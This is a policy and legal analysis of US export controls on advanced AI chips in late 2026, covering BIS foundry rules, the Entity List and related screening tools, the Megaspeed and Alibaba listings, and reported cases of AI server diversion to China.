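BIS made two changes for foundries in the rule that introduced controls on remote access through data centers. One affects ordinary chips from particular countries, and the other AI chips from unvetted designers anywhere.

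For ordinary chips, BIS no longer lets certain designers use the transistor count to overcome the presumption. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the change covers designers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and every country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as well as designers elsewhere if their ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. For these designers, only approved or authorized status now overcomes the presumption. A foundry must check the designer's location and its ultimate parent's headquarters separately.

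| Where the designer and its ultimate parent are | Before November 19, 2026 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and other D:5 countries | Transistor count | No way to overcome the presumption |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Transistor count or approved status | Approved status |
| Taiwan and partner countries such as Japan, South Korea and Germany | Transistor count, approved status or authorized status | No change |

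BIS now requires a foundry or packager to get a license to send an AI chip classified as 3A090.a anywhere in the world if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. The Malaysian start-up's dies would need a license even if the foundry shipped them to Japan.

If a Chinese company's chip cannot overcome the presumption, the foundry must treat it as a 3A090.a chip from an unapproved designer, so the worldwide license requirement applies.

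A Japanese start-up is in a better position, because its chip still escapes the presumption if an approved packager attests that it has 20 billion transistors. If the chip has 60 billion transistors, the start-up needs approved or authorized status, or the foundry needs a license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in the rule's summary that it wanted "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries. That aim is broader than catching falsely described AI chips, which helps explain why BIS removed a test that many harmless chips could pass.

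BIS released the rule on November 16 and put it into effect three days later, with a conditional 30-day allowance for goods already on their way, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Israel and Taiwan

Israel is a close US partner with many chip designers, but Israeli companies cannot be authorized because the country is in neither A:1 nor A:5. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by lawyers at Holland & Knight, predicts immediate disruption for Israeli designers of advanced chips unless BIS has already approved them. None of the 33 companies on the first approved list has its headquarters in Israel. Nvidia and Intel employ many engineers there, but both are on the list as American companies.

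Unless an Israeli start-up that designs AI accelerators has approved status, its foundry now needs a license to ship them to any destination, including Israel. The start-up's position on ordinary chips is less clear, because Israel is in D:4 but also in A:6, a partner group whose members BIS had exempted from the earlier license requirement for AI chips. The National Law Review's description of the lost transistor-count route makes no exception for partner groups, but BIS's summary refers to designers in places that "face a license requirement" for advanced chips, which may not include Israel.

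Taiwan is not in A:1 or A:5 either, but BIS named it separately in the conditions for authorized status. A Taiwanese designer can therefore be authorized while its application for approval is pending. MediaTek and Realtek have been on the approved list from the start. Commerce probably explains part of the difference between Israel and Taiwan. In 2025 BIS noted that Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries provided the vast majority of foundries' revenue, and it wanted most of that business to continue without licenses. A Taiwanese subsidiary of a company in mainland China does not qualify by being in Taiwan, because the conditions also cover its ultimate parent.

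### A phone chip and a car chip, before and after

Suppose a phone maker in Shenzhen designs its own 7 nm processor, with a die of 100 square millimeters and no HBM, and hires TSMC to make it. The company is on no US list.

Before November 19, 2026, TSMC had to presume that the processor was a data center AI chip. TSMC could overcome that presumption if it or an approved packager, such as ASE, packaged the processor in Taiwan and attested that the chip had about 9 billion transistors, less than a third of the limit. TSMC could then ship the processor to Shenzhen without a license.

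Because the designer is headquartered in China, the attestation has had no effect since that date, and the company cannot become approved or authorized. TSMC must treat the phone processor as a 3A090.a chip and get a license before shipping it, even if the phones will be assembled in Vietnam. BIS can grant the license, but the company has to wait for a decision on every new chip it wants to make.

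Suppose a Chinese carmaker designs the driver-assistance processor described earlier, with a TPP of 2,000, as a 7 nm die of 300 square millimeters. It counts as 27 billion transistors. Under the old rules, an attestation was enough to overcome the presumption, and the chip then fell outside 3A090.a because it was made for cars. Two of these dies in one package would have counted as 54 billion transistors, and the presumption would have stood even under the old rules. Under the new rules, the single-die version also needs a license.

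The same Shenzhen phone maker can still buy a processor that MediaTek or Qualcomm designed. Both are approved designers, so TSMC does not have to presume that their phone chips are AI chips, even if the phones are built and sold in China. The November change therefore restricts Chinese chip designers much more than Chinese users of ordinary chips.

### Shipment holds at TSMC and Samsung

The Financial Times reported on November 19 that TSMC and Samsung had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. The next day, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cited two unnamed people who said TSMC was halting affected orders at 16 nm and below. They said it was generally steering Chinese designers to its older 28 nm and 40 nm processes, provided their chips used neither HBM nor advanced packaging.

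TSMC's 28 nm process uses planar (flat) transistors, so the presumption does not apply to it. The conditions on HBM and packaging go beyond the presumption, but they make sense as a precaution because a designer could use advanced packaging to join many older dies and raise the TPP of the whole package. The burden on designers is large, because most leading AI chips use processes of 7 nm or smaller, and phone processors also moved past 28 nm long ago.

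TSMC also told staff to look more closely at customers' locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, according to the same two people. The checks cover orders from subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the US, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. TSMC has said only that it will follow the new rules.

The holds may also have affected companies with no connection to China. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had paused several shipments for both Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it reviewed their compliance. A source told Nikkei that the rule would delay shipments to many developers worldwide and hurt start-ups in Asia. TSMC had not confirmed the pause, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), and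 neither article gave the number of shipments or the length of the delays.

TSMC could plausibly hold a non-Chinese customer's order for several reasons. A designer in Singapore lost the transistor-count route on the same day as one in Shanghai. A European designer kept it, but TSMC might first want to check who owns the company. A designer of large AI chips might have applied for approval in April, only for its authorization to expire before BIS decided. Only some of these holds would end once TSMC finished its paperwork.

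### Worries in South Korea

South Korean companies have a different problem, since the rule affects their customers more than it affects them. ETNews, a South Korean technology newspaper, reported on November 17 that the transistor-count route had mainly been used by smaller chip designers without approved status. They could take a design to a foundry such as Samsung's, use an approved packager and ship without waiting for US approval. The newspaper called this a fast track and warned that closing it could hurt both Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packagers.

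Six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. Their attestation could previously release a chip for any designer in the world. It no longer does so for an unapproved designer from China or Singapore, although it still helps a designer from Japan or Germany. How much business the packagers lose will depend on how many of their customers came from the affected countries, and ETNews gave no figure for that.

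### Whether the rule needed to catch ordinary chips

Nikkei's source complained that the rule goes far beyond data center chips, to phone processors, driver-assistance systems and consumer electronics. That is a fair description of who now needs a license. But the presumption had covered 16 nm chips since January 2025, although some coverage suggested that BIS added them in November. The November change was that designers from China and the other affected countries can no longer rebut the presumption for an ordinary chip by having a trusted company count its transistors.

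In January 2025, BIS itself defended that proof, writing that a chip was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip if an approved packager could confirm that it was under the limit. The attestation came from TSMC, ASE or another company that BIS had vetted, so a customer could not easily corrupt it with a false description. Huawei's Ascend dies are well over 333 square millimeters, so the original rule, properly followed, would have stopped an unvetted designer from ordering them.

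The case for closing the route is that transistor count is a poor measure of computing power. A 7 nm die of 330 square millimeters counts as 29.7 billion transistors, just under the limit. If its performance density were 5.92, its TPP would be about 1,950, and it would meet the definition of 3A090.a. The chip would pass the transistor test even though the performance thresholds control it, and the foundry would again depend on the customer's claims about its speed.

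ETNews says the new rule targets this kind of splitting, in which Chinese investors set up companies in Southeast Asia and order AI chips in pieces small enough to pass export controls. The article does not name a company that did so. The closest evidence comes from a separate source, who told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process before November 19. Reuters could not verify the arrangements, and the chips may have been below the performance thresholds and lawful.

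If BIS had kept the route open with a lower transistor limit, a limit low enough to stop small AI dies would also have caught processors for the newest phones. A limit of 10 billion transistors would have released the Shenzhen phone maker's processor and stopped the 330-square-millimeter die. But the newest phone processors have far more than 10 billion transistors, and an AI die with the H100's performance density of 19.4 needs only about 82 square millimeters to reach a TPP of 1,600, which makes it smaller than the Shenzhen company's processor. A buyer would need about ten of these small AI dies to match one H100 and would lose performance in the links between them, but BIS adopted the density threshold in 2023 because it took seriously the possibility that buyers would combine them.

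A foundry therefore cannot tell ordinary chips from AI chips by size alone. It could use other evidence, such as large multiplier arrays in the layout or a phone processor's built-in modem, and TSMC was reportedly checking the computing power of Chinese designs before November. BIS could have asked vetted foundries to run such checks and released the chips that passed. It instead chose licenses, which give US officials the final decision but require a government agency to review routine phone and car chips. Whether this tradeoff is reasonable depends heavily on how quickly BIS handles the applications, which it has yet to show.

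BIS issued the rule as an interim measure and can still change it. The public comment period runs until January 19, 2027. By early December 2026, news outlets had reported no BIS clarification on ordinary chips or the position of Israeli designers.

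## Government lists, warning letters and company no-sell lists

Foundries must check their customers for ties to companies on US screening lists, and sellers further down the supply chain, from server makers to small distributors, also check the names on their orders. These checks can fail if a listed company buys through a subsidiary with a different name, or if officials decide to list a company but never publish the decision.

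The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps three public lists of foreign buyers. It also writes privately to suppliers, and suppliers keep their own lists.

### The Entity List

The End-User Review Committee decides which companies go on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and its other members come from State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities, Revision of an Entry, and Removal of Entries* (2024). The committee can add a company by majority vote, but must be unanimous to remove one.

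The Bureau of Industry and Security says the committee's "reasonable cause to believe" must rest on "specific and articulable facts". American police need the same kind of facts to stop someone on the street, and a court needs far more to convict. The facts may concern a company's past or current actions against US interests, or only a significant risk that it will act against them.

Each entry on the list states which goods need a license and how BIS will judge applications. The strictest entries require a license for everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), even American-made cables, and carry a presumption of denial. BIS publishes additions in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, usually with a short reason. It does not have to warn the company or invite comments first.

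A listed company can ask the committee to remove it, and BIS estimates that the request takes 15 hours to prepare. In November 2025 BIS removed Arrow China Electronics Trade, a unit of the American distributor Arrow Electronics, about a month after listing it. The committee had reviewed additional information and found no significant risk, according to *U.S. Department Of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement Of The Affiliates Rule* (Rhee, 2025). Rhee's law firm represented Arrow. Few Chinese companies could expect such a quick removal.

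### The Unverified List

BIS can add a company to the Unverified List without a committee vote and without accusing it of wrongdoing. It does so when it cannot confirm that a foreign buyer is genuine and reliable, often because officials could not complete an end-use check, a visit to see whether goods are where the buyer said they would be.

Exporters can still sell to the company, but they cannot use license exceptions, which let some controlled goods be exported without a license. If the goods need no license, the exporter must first get a signed statement in which the buyer promises to follow the rules and cooperate with checks. BIS removes a company from the list once it can verify the company.

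A company can also move from the Unverified List to the stricter Entity List. Since October 2022, BIS's policy has been to start the Entity List process if a foreign government is still blocking a check 60 days after the company was added to the Unverified List. The Chinese memory maker YMTC was added to the Unverified List that October and to the Entity List in December.

### The Military End-User List

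This list names companies that the same committee believes pose an unacceptable risk that goods will be used in, or diverted to, a military end use. For listed buyers in China, the license requirement covers only a set range of goods, many of which would otherwise need no license. Exporters can always apply, but BIS generally presumes that it will deny the license, as it does for the Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

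The list is incomplete by design. A seller that knows an unlisted Chinese buyer supports the military faces the same license requirement, so a buyer's absence from the list does not show that a sale needs no license. The list matters more for ordinary electronics than for advanced AI chips, which already need a license for any buyer in China.

### Letters to suppliers

BIS can also tell an individual company that it needs a license for particular goods, customers or destinations. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, after the wording of the regulations. According to the National Law Review, the November 2026 rule on remote access also lets BIS use such notices to tell a supplier that certain items present an unacceptable risk of ending up in a data center that serves Chinese companies above the permitted scale.

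BIS does not publish the letters, but a publicly traded company may have to disclose one, as Nvidia did with the H20. A letter binds only its recipient, so a competitor may be free to keep selling similar goods until it gets its own letter. The customer may never learn why its orders stopped, and it has no formal way to appeal because the letter is not addressed to it. Only BIS can end the restriction, by withdrawing the letter or replacing it with a public rule.

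In May 2025, BIS sent letters that stopped Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens from selling chip design software to China without a license. It withdrew them about five weeks later, as the US and China carried out a trade agreement. BIS could impose and lift the restriction quickly because it did not need a committee vote or a public rule.

A milder kind of letter warns a supplier that one of its customers may be diverting goods. The letter does not create a license requirement, but a supplier that ignores it would struggle to argue later that it was unaware of a high probability of diversion.

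### Suppliers' own no-sell lists

A supplier can refuse to deal with a customer for almost any reason, without a government finding. Nvidia put Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud computing company, on its "no sell" list in June 2025. The Commerce Department had asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May, according to Pereira in *US Blacklists Megaspeed Over AI Chip Diversion and Security Concerns*.

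A no-sell list works faster than the Entity List, but it binds only the supplier and any distributors whose contracts require them to follow it. Other sellers of the same hardware may not know about it. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments disclosed that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its list about 17 months earlier. To get off such a list, a company has to persuade the supplier, which does not have to explain its decision or hear an appeal.

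| Instrument | Who decides | Evidence | Effect | Public? | Way off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Interagency committee, by majority | Reasonable cause to believe in involvement or significant risk | License for the goods in the entry, usually refused | Yes | Unanimous committee vote |
| Unverified List | BIS | BIS could not verify the buyer | No license exceptions; signed statement from buyer | Yes | BIS verifies the buyer |
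| Military End-User List | Same committee, by majority | Unacceptable risk of military use or diversion | License for a set range of goods, usually refused | Yes, but incomplete | Unanimous committee vote |
| "Is informed" letter | BIS | Unacceptable risk of a restricted use or diversion | Recipient needs a license for the sales described | No | BIS withdraws it |
| No-sell list | The supplier | Whatever the supplier finds convincing | Supplier refuses to sell | No | Supplier changes its mind |

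### The listing of Megaspeed and six other companies

On November 23, 2026, BIS filed Federal Register document 2026-23999, which put seven companies on the Entity List. US authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law. The seven companies are:

- Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd., in Singapore.
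- Swiftdata Pte. Ltd., its parent company, also in Singapore.
- Speedmatrix Sdn. Bhd., its wholly owned subsidiary in Malaysia.
- MSFusion Sdn. Bhd., in Malaysia. Megaspeed named it as a wholly owned subsidiary in 2024, but by 2026 its only shareholder was a Cayman Islands company.
- PT Megaspeed International, which BIS listed under Malaysia.
- Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd.
- Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Pte. Ltd., a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

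Two of the entries raise factual questions. Malaysia's trade ministry said that PT Megaspeed International is not a Malaysian entity, and The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* describes it as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. A week before the listing, MSFusion denied any equity links with Megaspeed, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. BIS can list a company without an ownership link, but the denial matters if BIS relied on one.

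BIS gave the same reason for all seven, a "significant risk" that they were diverting advanced computing products or would do so. The wording follows the forward-looking part of the committee's standard, so BIS could list the companies without finding that any of them had diverted a chip. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* pointed out that BIS did not identify the products or the intended recipients. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether BIS has undisclosed evidence of past diversion or inferred the risk from the companies' business ties.

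Sellers anywhere in the world now need a license to supply the seven companies with anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume that it should refuse. For example, a distributor in Singapore would need a license to send Speedmatrix an American-made power supply, even though the part has nothing to do with AI. Goods already in transit could still be delivered under the old rules within 30 days of the filing, or by December 23.

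The listing does not confiscate the chips Megaspeed already has or forbid it to run them. A landlord can still rent it space, because floor space is not an export. But replacement parts and American software updates may need licenses, so a data center could gradually deteriorate. BIS also regards any dealings with a listed company as a red flag, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Malaysia went further than the US rule requires, and its investment agency was preparing to advise data center operators not to host the companies, lease them space or provide them with services.

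### Alibaba's objection

Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" because Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions". It said it would use all legal avenues to protect its rights.

Apex's known connection to Megaspeed is financial. An unnamed person quoted in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* said Apex prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, and took a pledge over some of their assets. The person said data center companies and their customers commonly make such arrangements. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* cites corporate records showing that Speedmatrix pledged computing and network equipment to Apex in June 2024.

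Renting chips remotely was generally lawful until BIS began to control it on November 19, 2026. If Apex did no more than that, its past conduct would be a weak reason to suspect it of diversion. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* reported that it was unclear which specific findings led to the listing.

The pledge may be a reason for concern. If Speedmatrix failed to meet its obligations, Apex, which has a Chinese parent, would have a legal claim to restricted chips. Taking possession would require a US license, and nothing published suggests that Apex tried to take them. But BIS can list a company for a significant risk of future diversion, so Alibaba's denial of past diversion does not fully answer BIS's stated reason. Alibaba can fairly object that BIS has not explained why Apex poses that risk.

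Alibaba has fewer grounds to challenge a BIS decision in court than it had to challenge the Pentagon. In June 2026 it contested its place on the Pentagon's list of companies that allegedly support the Chinese military, and in October a federal judge ruled in its favor and blocked certain Pentagon restrictions. That case concerned a different law. The export control statute exempts BIS's decisions from the usual public notice rules and from ordinary court review of agency action, which leaves mainly constitutional claims and arguments that BIS exceeded its authority. Apex can also petition the committee, where a single department could block its removal.

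### Footnote 4

A license requirement for "all items subject to the EAR" does not cover every product that contains American technology. For example, a networking chip that a Taiwanese factory makes on American machines and ships directly to Singapore may fall outside the EAR, because it is not an advanced AI chip, may have little American content by value, and never entered the US.

Footnote 4 closes much of this gap for particular companies. If BIS attaches the footnote to a company's entry, as it did with Sophgo's, a special version of the foreign direct product rule applies to goods bound for that company. It covers many foreign-made electronics and computing products, including ones that are not advanced, if they are the direct product of US technology or software or are made in plants with essential US equipment. The networking chip would then be subject to the EAR and need a license.

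None of the seven entries of November 2026 has it. Chris McGuire, a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, argued that the listing would therefore have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia's AI processors, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. He suggested that BIS had either made a mistake or deliberately narrowed the restrictions.

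BIS rejected this reading. Its spokesperson Thomas Wackman said, according to Pereira, that exporting any advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever the chips are made. A Commerce official added that existing rules already give BIS jurisdiction over all AI chips shipped abroad.

The regulations support BIS's position on advanced chips. Nvidia's Taiwanese-made processors are already subject to the EAR because the advanced computing rule applies worldwide, so the Entity List requirement applies to them without Footnote 4. McGuire's argument would have been stronger if BIS had ended that worldwide scope when it removed the AI Diffusion Rule a few days earlier.

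McGuire acknowledged that the November 19 rule already required licenses for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The listing makes those licenses harder to get, since BIS now presumes it will deny them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* concluded that, because the listing omits the footnote, Megaspeed may still be able to buy some foreign-made networking chips, weaker AI processors and other data center hardware outside the EAR. These would not replace the most powerful Nvidia chips, but they could help keep an existing data center running. BIS has not explained why it left the footnote out.

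### The affiliates rule

BIS had to name Megaspeed's subsidiaries one by one because a listing normally covers the named company and its branches, but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, even those it wholly owns. A listed company can therefore create a new subsidiary and place orders through it until BIS lists that one as well.

On September 30, 2025, BIS published the affiliates rule, which applies Entity List restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50 percent owned by listed companies, even if it is not on any list itself. The rule also covers affiliates of companies on the Military End-User List and of some people and companies under US sanctions, but not affiliates of companies on the Unverified List.

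The calculation adds up the stakes of all listed owners and follows ownership through intermediate companies. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies with stakes of 30 and 20 percent, which together reach the threshold. If a listed company owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 50 percent of a server reseller, the rule covers both the holding company and the reseller. The listed company's economic share in the reseller is only 30 percent, but the holding company is itself covered and owns half of the reseller. If the listed company owned 49 percent of the holding company, neither would be covered unless other listed owners made up the difference.

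Control does not count toward the ownership threshold. A listed company that held 40 percent of the shares and most of the board seats would fall below it, although a seller should treat this as a warning sign. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). A company owned 45 percent by an ordinary listed company and 5 percent by one subject to Footnote 4 would therefore be subject to Footnote 4 too.

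Sellers would have to do more than search for names. If a seller knew that a listed company owned part of its customer but not how much, it would have to find out the percentage or apply for a license. The percentage is hard to find in many countries because company registers do not show the ultimate owners.

BIS suspended the rule on November 10, 2025, less than six weeks after publishing it, as part of a trade truce in which Beijing suspended restrictions on rare earth mineral exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) sets the suspension to last until November 9, 2026, and amends the regulations so that the rule returns the next day.

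The rule did not return on that date. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two governments had extended the truce, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the deadline to January 10, 2027. BIS gave no substantive reason for extending the suspension, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), but the truce ends on the same date.

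In early December 2026, the older standard still applied. If the affiliates rule had been in force, listing Swiftdata alone would have covered Megaspeed and Speedmatrix, provided that Swiftdata owns at least half of Megaspeed. It would probably not have covered MSFusion, whose registered shareholder is an unlisted Cayman company. Any new subsidiary Megaspeed creates during the suspension is outside the listing until BIS names it, although sellers would still have to resolve obvious red flags and follow the rules on AI chips.

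### Inspur and Aivres

The case of the Chinese server maker Inspur shows how much depends on how a company is owned and where it is incorporated. BIS put Inspur Group on the Entity List in March 2023 and added six of its subsidiaries in March 2025. It did not add Aivres, a server maker based in California.

Asia Times reported that Inspur's Shenzhen-listed unit called its wholly owned American distributor Aivres Systems in an August 2023 filing, after calling it Inspur Systems in an earlier one, and that the unit's annual report published in April 2024 no longer mentioned Aivres. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Inspur held a 33 percent stake in Aivres.

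A stake of that size would not reach the affiliates rule's threshold unless other listed companies owned another 17 percent. Some Chinese commentators have said that the state-owned China Greatwall Technology Group now fully controls Aivres, but they cited no official announcement. If they are right, Aivres may have no listed owner, because Greatwall is not on the Entity List.

The size of Inspur's stake in Aivres may not matter, because the affiliates rule excludes US companies such as Aivres. Adding Aivres to the Entity List by name would also be legally awkward, since the export control statute authorizes a list of "foreign persons". Nvidia's sales of server components to Aivres inside the US are not exports, so they need no export license.

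The controls apply when Aivres ships servers abroad. The New York Times found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to Asia Times. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell processors, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100 and H200. The New York Times reported that the servers ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba. If those customers only rented computing power, the exports may have been lawful at the time. The Wall Street Journal made the more serious allegation that some Aivres-built servers were diverted into China after reaching Southeast Asia. An Nvidia spokesman said the company does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners that help ensure compliance.

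The November 2026 rule affects this business more directly than the affiliates rule would. Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia now generally need a license, whoever owns the exporter. BIS can also restrict Aivres without adding it to the Entity List, by sending an "is informed" letter or, if it finds evidence of violations, by issuing an order denying the company export privileges. No such step had become public by early December.

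### The listings that Commerce did not publish

In June 2026, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported that the government had held off blacklisting more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. One source said that at least 75 of them were Chinese companies in advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and AI. Two unnamed people said that the committee had approved DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and other companies for the Entity List in 2025, but Commerce had not published the decisions.

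A State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips. Reuters could not reach DeepSeek or CXMT for comment. Another source said officials had identified dozens of Chinese companies as sellers of restricted Nvidia chips to universities in China. BIS had not listed these companies either.

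According to Philip Luck of CSIS, BIS had added no names since October 9, 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. The gap lasted more than 13 months, until the Megaspeed listing.

There is strong evidence that diplomacy was the main reason for the pause in listings, though part of it comes from unnamed people. They told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. The timing fits, since the two governments reached their truce three weeks after the last additions before the pause. Washington also openly suspended the affiliates rule as part of the same truce. When listings resumed, all seven companies added were in Southeast Asia rather than China, although one belongs to Alibaba.

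After the reported delay in blacklisting DeepSeek, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson repeated China's opposition to the Entity List. An expert quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the delay, if true, a positive signal for relations.

BIS did not tell Reuters why the listings had stopped, but said that it uses "many policy and enforcement tools" every day. A private letter or a criminal investigation may do more than a listing, and secrecy can help investigators because a public listing may prompt a suspect to move its goods. But neither point easily explains why Commerce held back listings for more than 100 companies after the committee had approved them. Secrecy was also of little use in Megaspeed's case after June 2025, when BIS agents and Singaporean police visited the company, according to a Commerce and Justice statement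 recounted in Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026).

Bessent said that Treasury, State, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had agreed for months that Megaspeed should be listed, but that "Commerce has the pen", according to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026). Treasury, State and the Pentagon would have formed a majority if all five departments on the committee had voted, but Bessent did not say whether there was a vote. Commerce writes and publishes the rules, so it can delay a listing that the other departments want. President Trump later backed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the dispute.

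Diplomacy can be a legitimate reason to delay a listing. Rare earths matter to American chipmakers and defense companies, and a listing does less damage to a target that can set up a new company within weeks. Luck compared the process to whack-a-mole but concluded that the government has to keep listing companies as they appear.

How much a delay in listing matters depends on the company. DeepSeek is in China, so it already needs a license to buy advanced AI chips. Listing it would still matter, because BIS reviews license applications for H200-class chips case by case but would normally presume denial for a listed buyer. Delay probably does more harm when it involves ordinary goods and obscure companies. One of Reuters' sources said that several of the companies awaiting listing had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland, and that listing lesser-known companies matters more because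 American suppliers may not know what they do.

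## How AI servers are diverted through assemblers and distributors

The first buyer of an AI server often resells it, so the server maker may never learn who ends up using it. The Sophgo affair concerned bare dies, but the cases that prosecutors have since brought in the US, Singapore and Taiwan concern complete servers or the circuit boards inside them.

### Why diversion usually starts after assembly

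A bare die is of little use to most buyers until a company packages it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and builds it into a server. Nvidia deals directly with most of the few companies that can do this work. A finished server, by contrast, runs in any data center with enough electricity, and any trader can sell it.

US rules also left more room for diversion at this stage. Until BIS began requiring licenses for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia in November 2026, US officials did not have to review most sales there in advance. In most cases, only the onward shipment broke the rules, and the original supplier usually had no part in it.

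Diverting AI servers to China brings large profits. Servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell-generation chip, sell there for about $1 million each, nearly double the American price, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026).

Court papers from the three countries describe a similar pattern. A company in a permitted country tells the supplier that it will use the servers itself, or names another acceptable user. After delivery, the servers pass to an intermediary and then to China, often through another country. In two of the cases, prosecutors also allege that the supplier's employees helped.

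### What each company can see

Nvidia sells mainly to server makers and other large partners, and it may review the final buyer if an order is big enough. The server maker sees a purchase order and a signed statement about who will use the servers, but it often sells through a distributor that deals with that user. The distributor knows who asked for the servers and who paid. The operator of the data center where the servers are supposed to go knows how much space and power the customer has rented.

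The information that would often expose a false buyer is split among different companies. A supplier paid by a local company, for example, does not see where that company got the money. The server maker can use a serial number to identify the customer that first received a machine, but does not find out if the machine is later moved.

### Operation Gatekeeper

In *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the US Department of Justice announced in December 2025 that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports in a case that began with sales inside the US. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Hsu and the company received more than $50 million that originated in China.

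According to court papers reviewed by The Wire China, Hsu bought the chips from Lenovo, which has headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The first order was for 60 baseboards, which each connect up to eight chips, for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the US, but the buyer was in Shenzhen. For a later order of 300 baseboards, worth $55.6 million, Hsu named an AI company in Thailand, but the buyer was a Hong Kong logistics company. BIS agents stopped the first part of that order in Atlanta in February 2025.

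Nothing in the court papers indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Lenovo called the business "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. A sale within the US is not an export, so this is a strong defense for the first order, but it is weaker for the second because Lenovo had been told that the boards would leave the country. Exporting them to Thailand did not require a license at the time, so Lenovo had to judge for itself whether a little-known Houston company was a plausible supplier of 2,400 chips to a Thai AI firm. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked whether Lenovo should have done better due diligence.

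Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. They allege that Gong directed a relabeling operation in warehouses around New York, and that Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, helped organize inspections of the goods and agreed to conceal their destination. Both pleaded not guilty, and in early 2026 they were awaiting a jury trial in Houston. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, with sentencing set for February 18, 2026.

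The investigation depended partly on luck, since a tip led BIS agents to the New Jersey warehouse in May 2025. By then the network had sent chips through Canada, and two consignments had come from a different vendor in Massachusetts.

### Aperia and the 917 servers

Singapore prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, three executives of the Aperia Group, a group of local companies, assured Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers that it actually passed on. The charges are for fraud because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

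In February 2025, prosecutors charged Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei Zhaolun; its head of sales, Aaron Woon Guo Jie; and Li Ming, who controlled another company. They charged Aperia's finance chief, Jenny Lim, in April 2026 and four companies in July. The Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026) announced the latest charges on November 13, against Shi Bingzhe and two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, which bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025.

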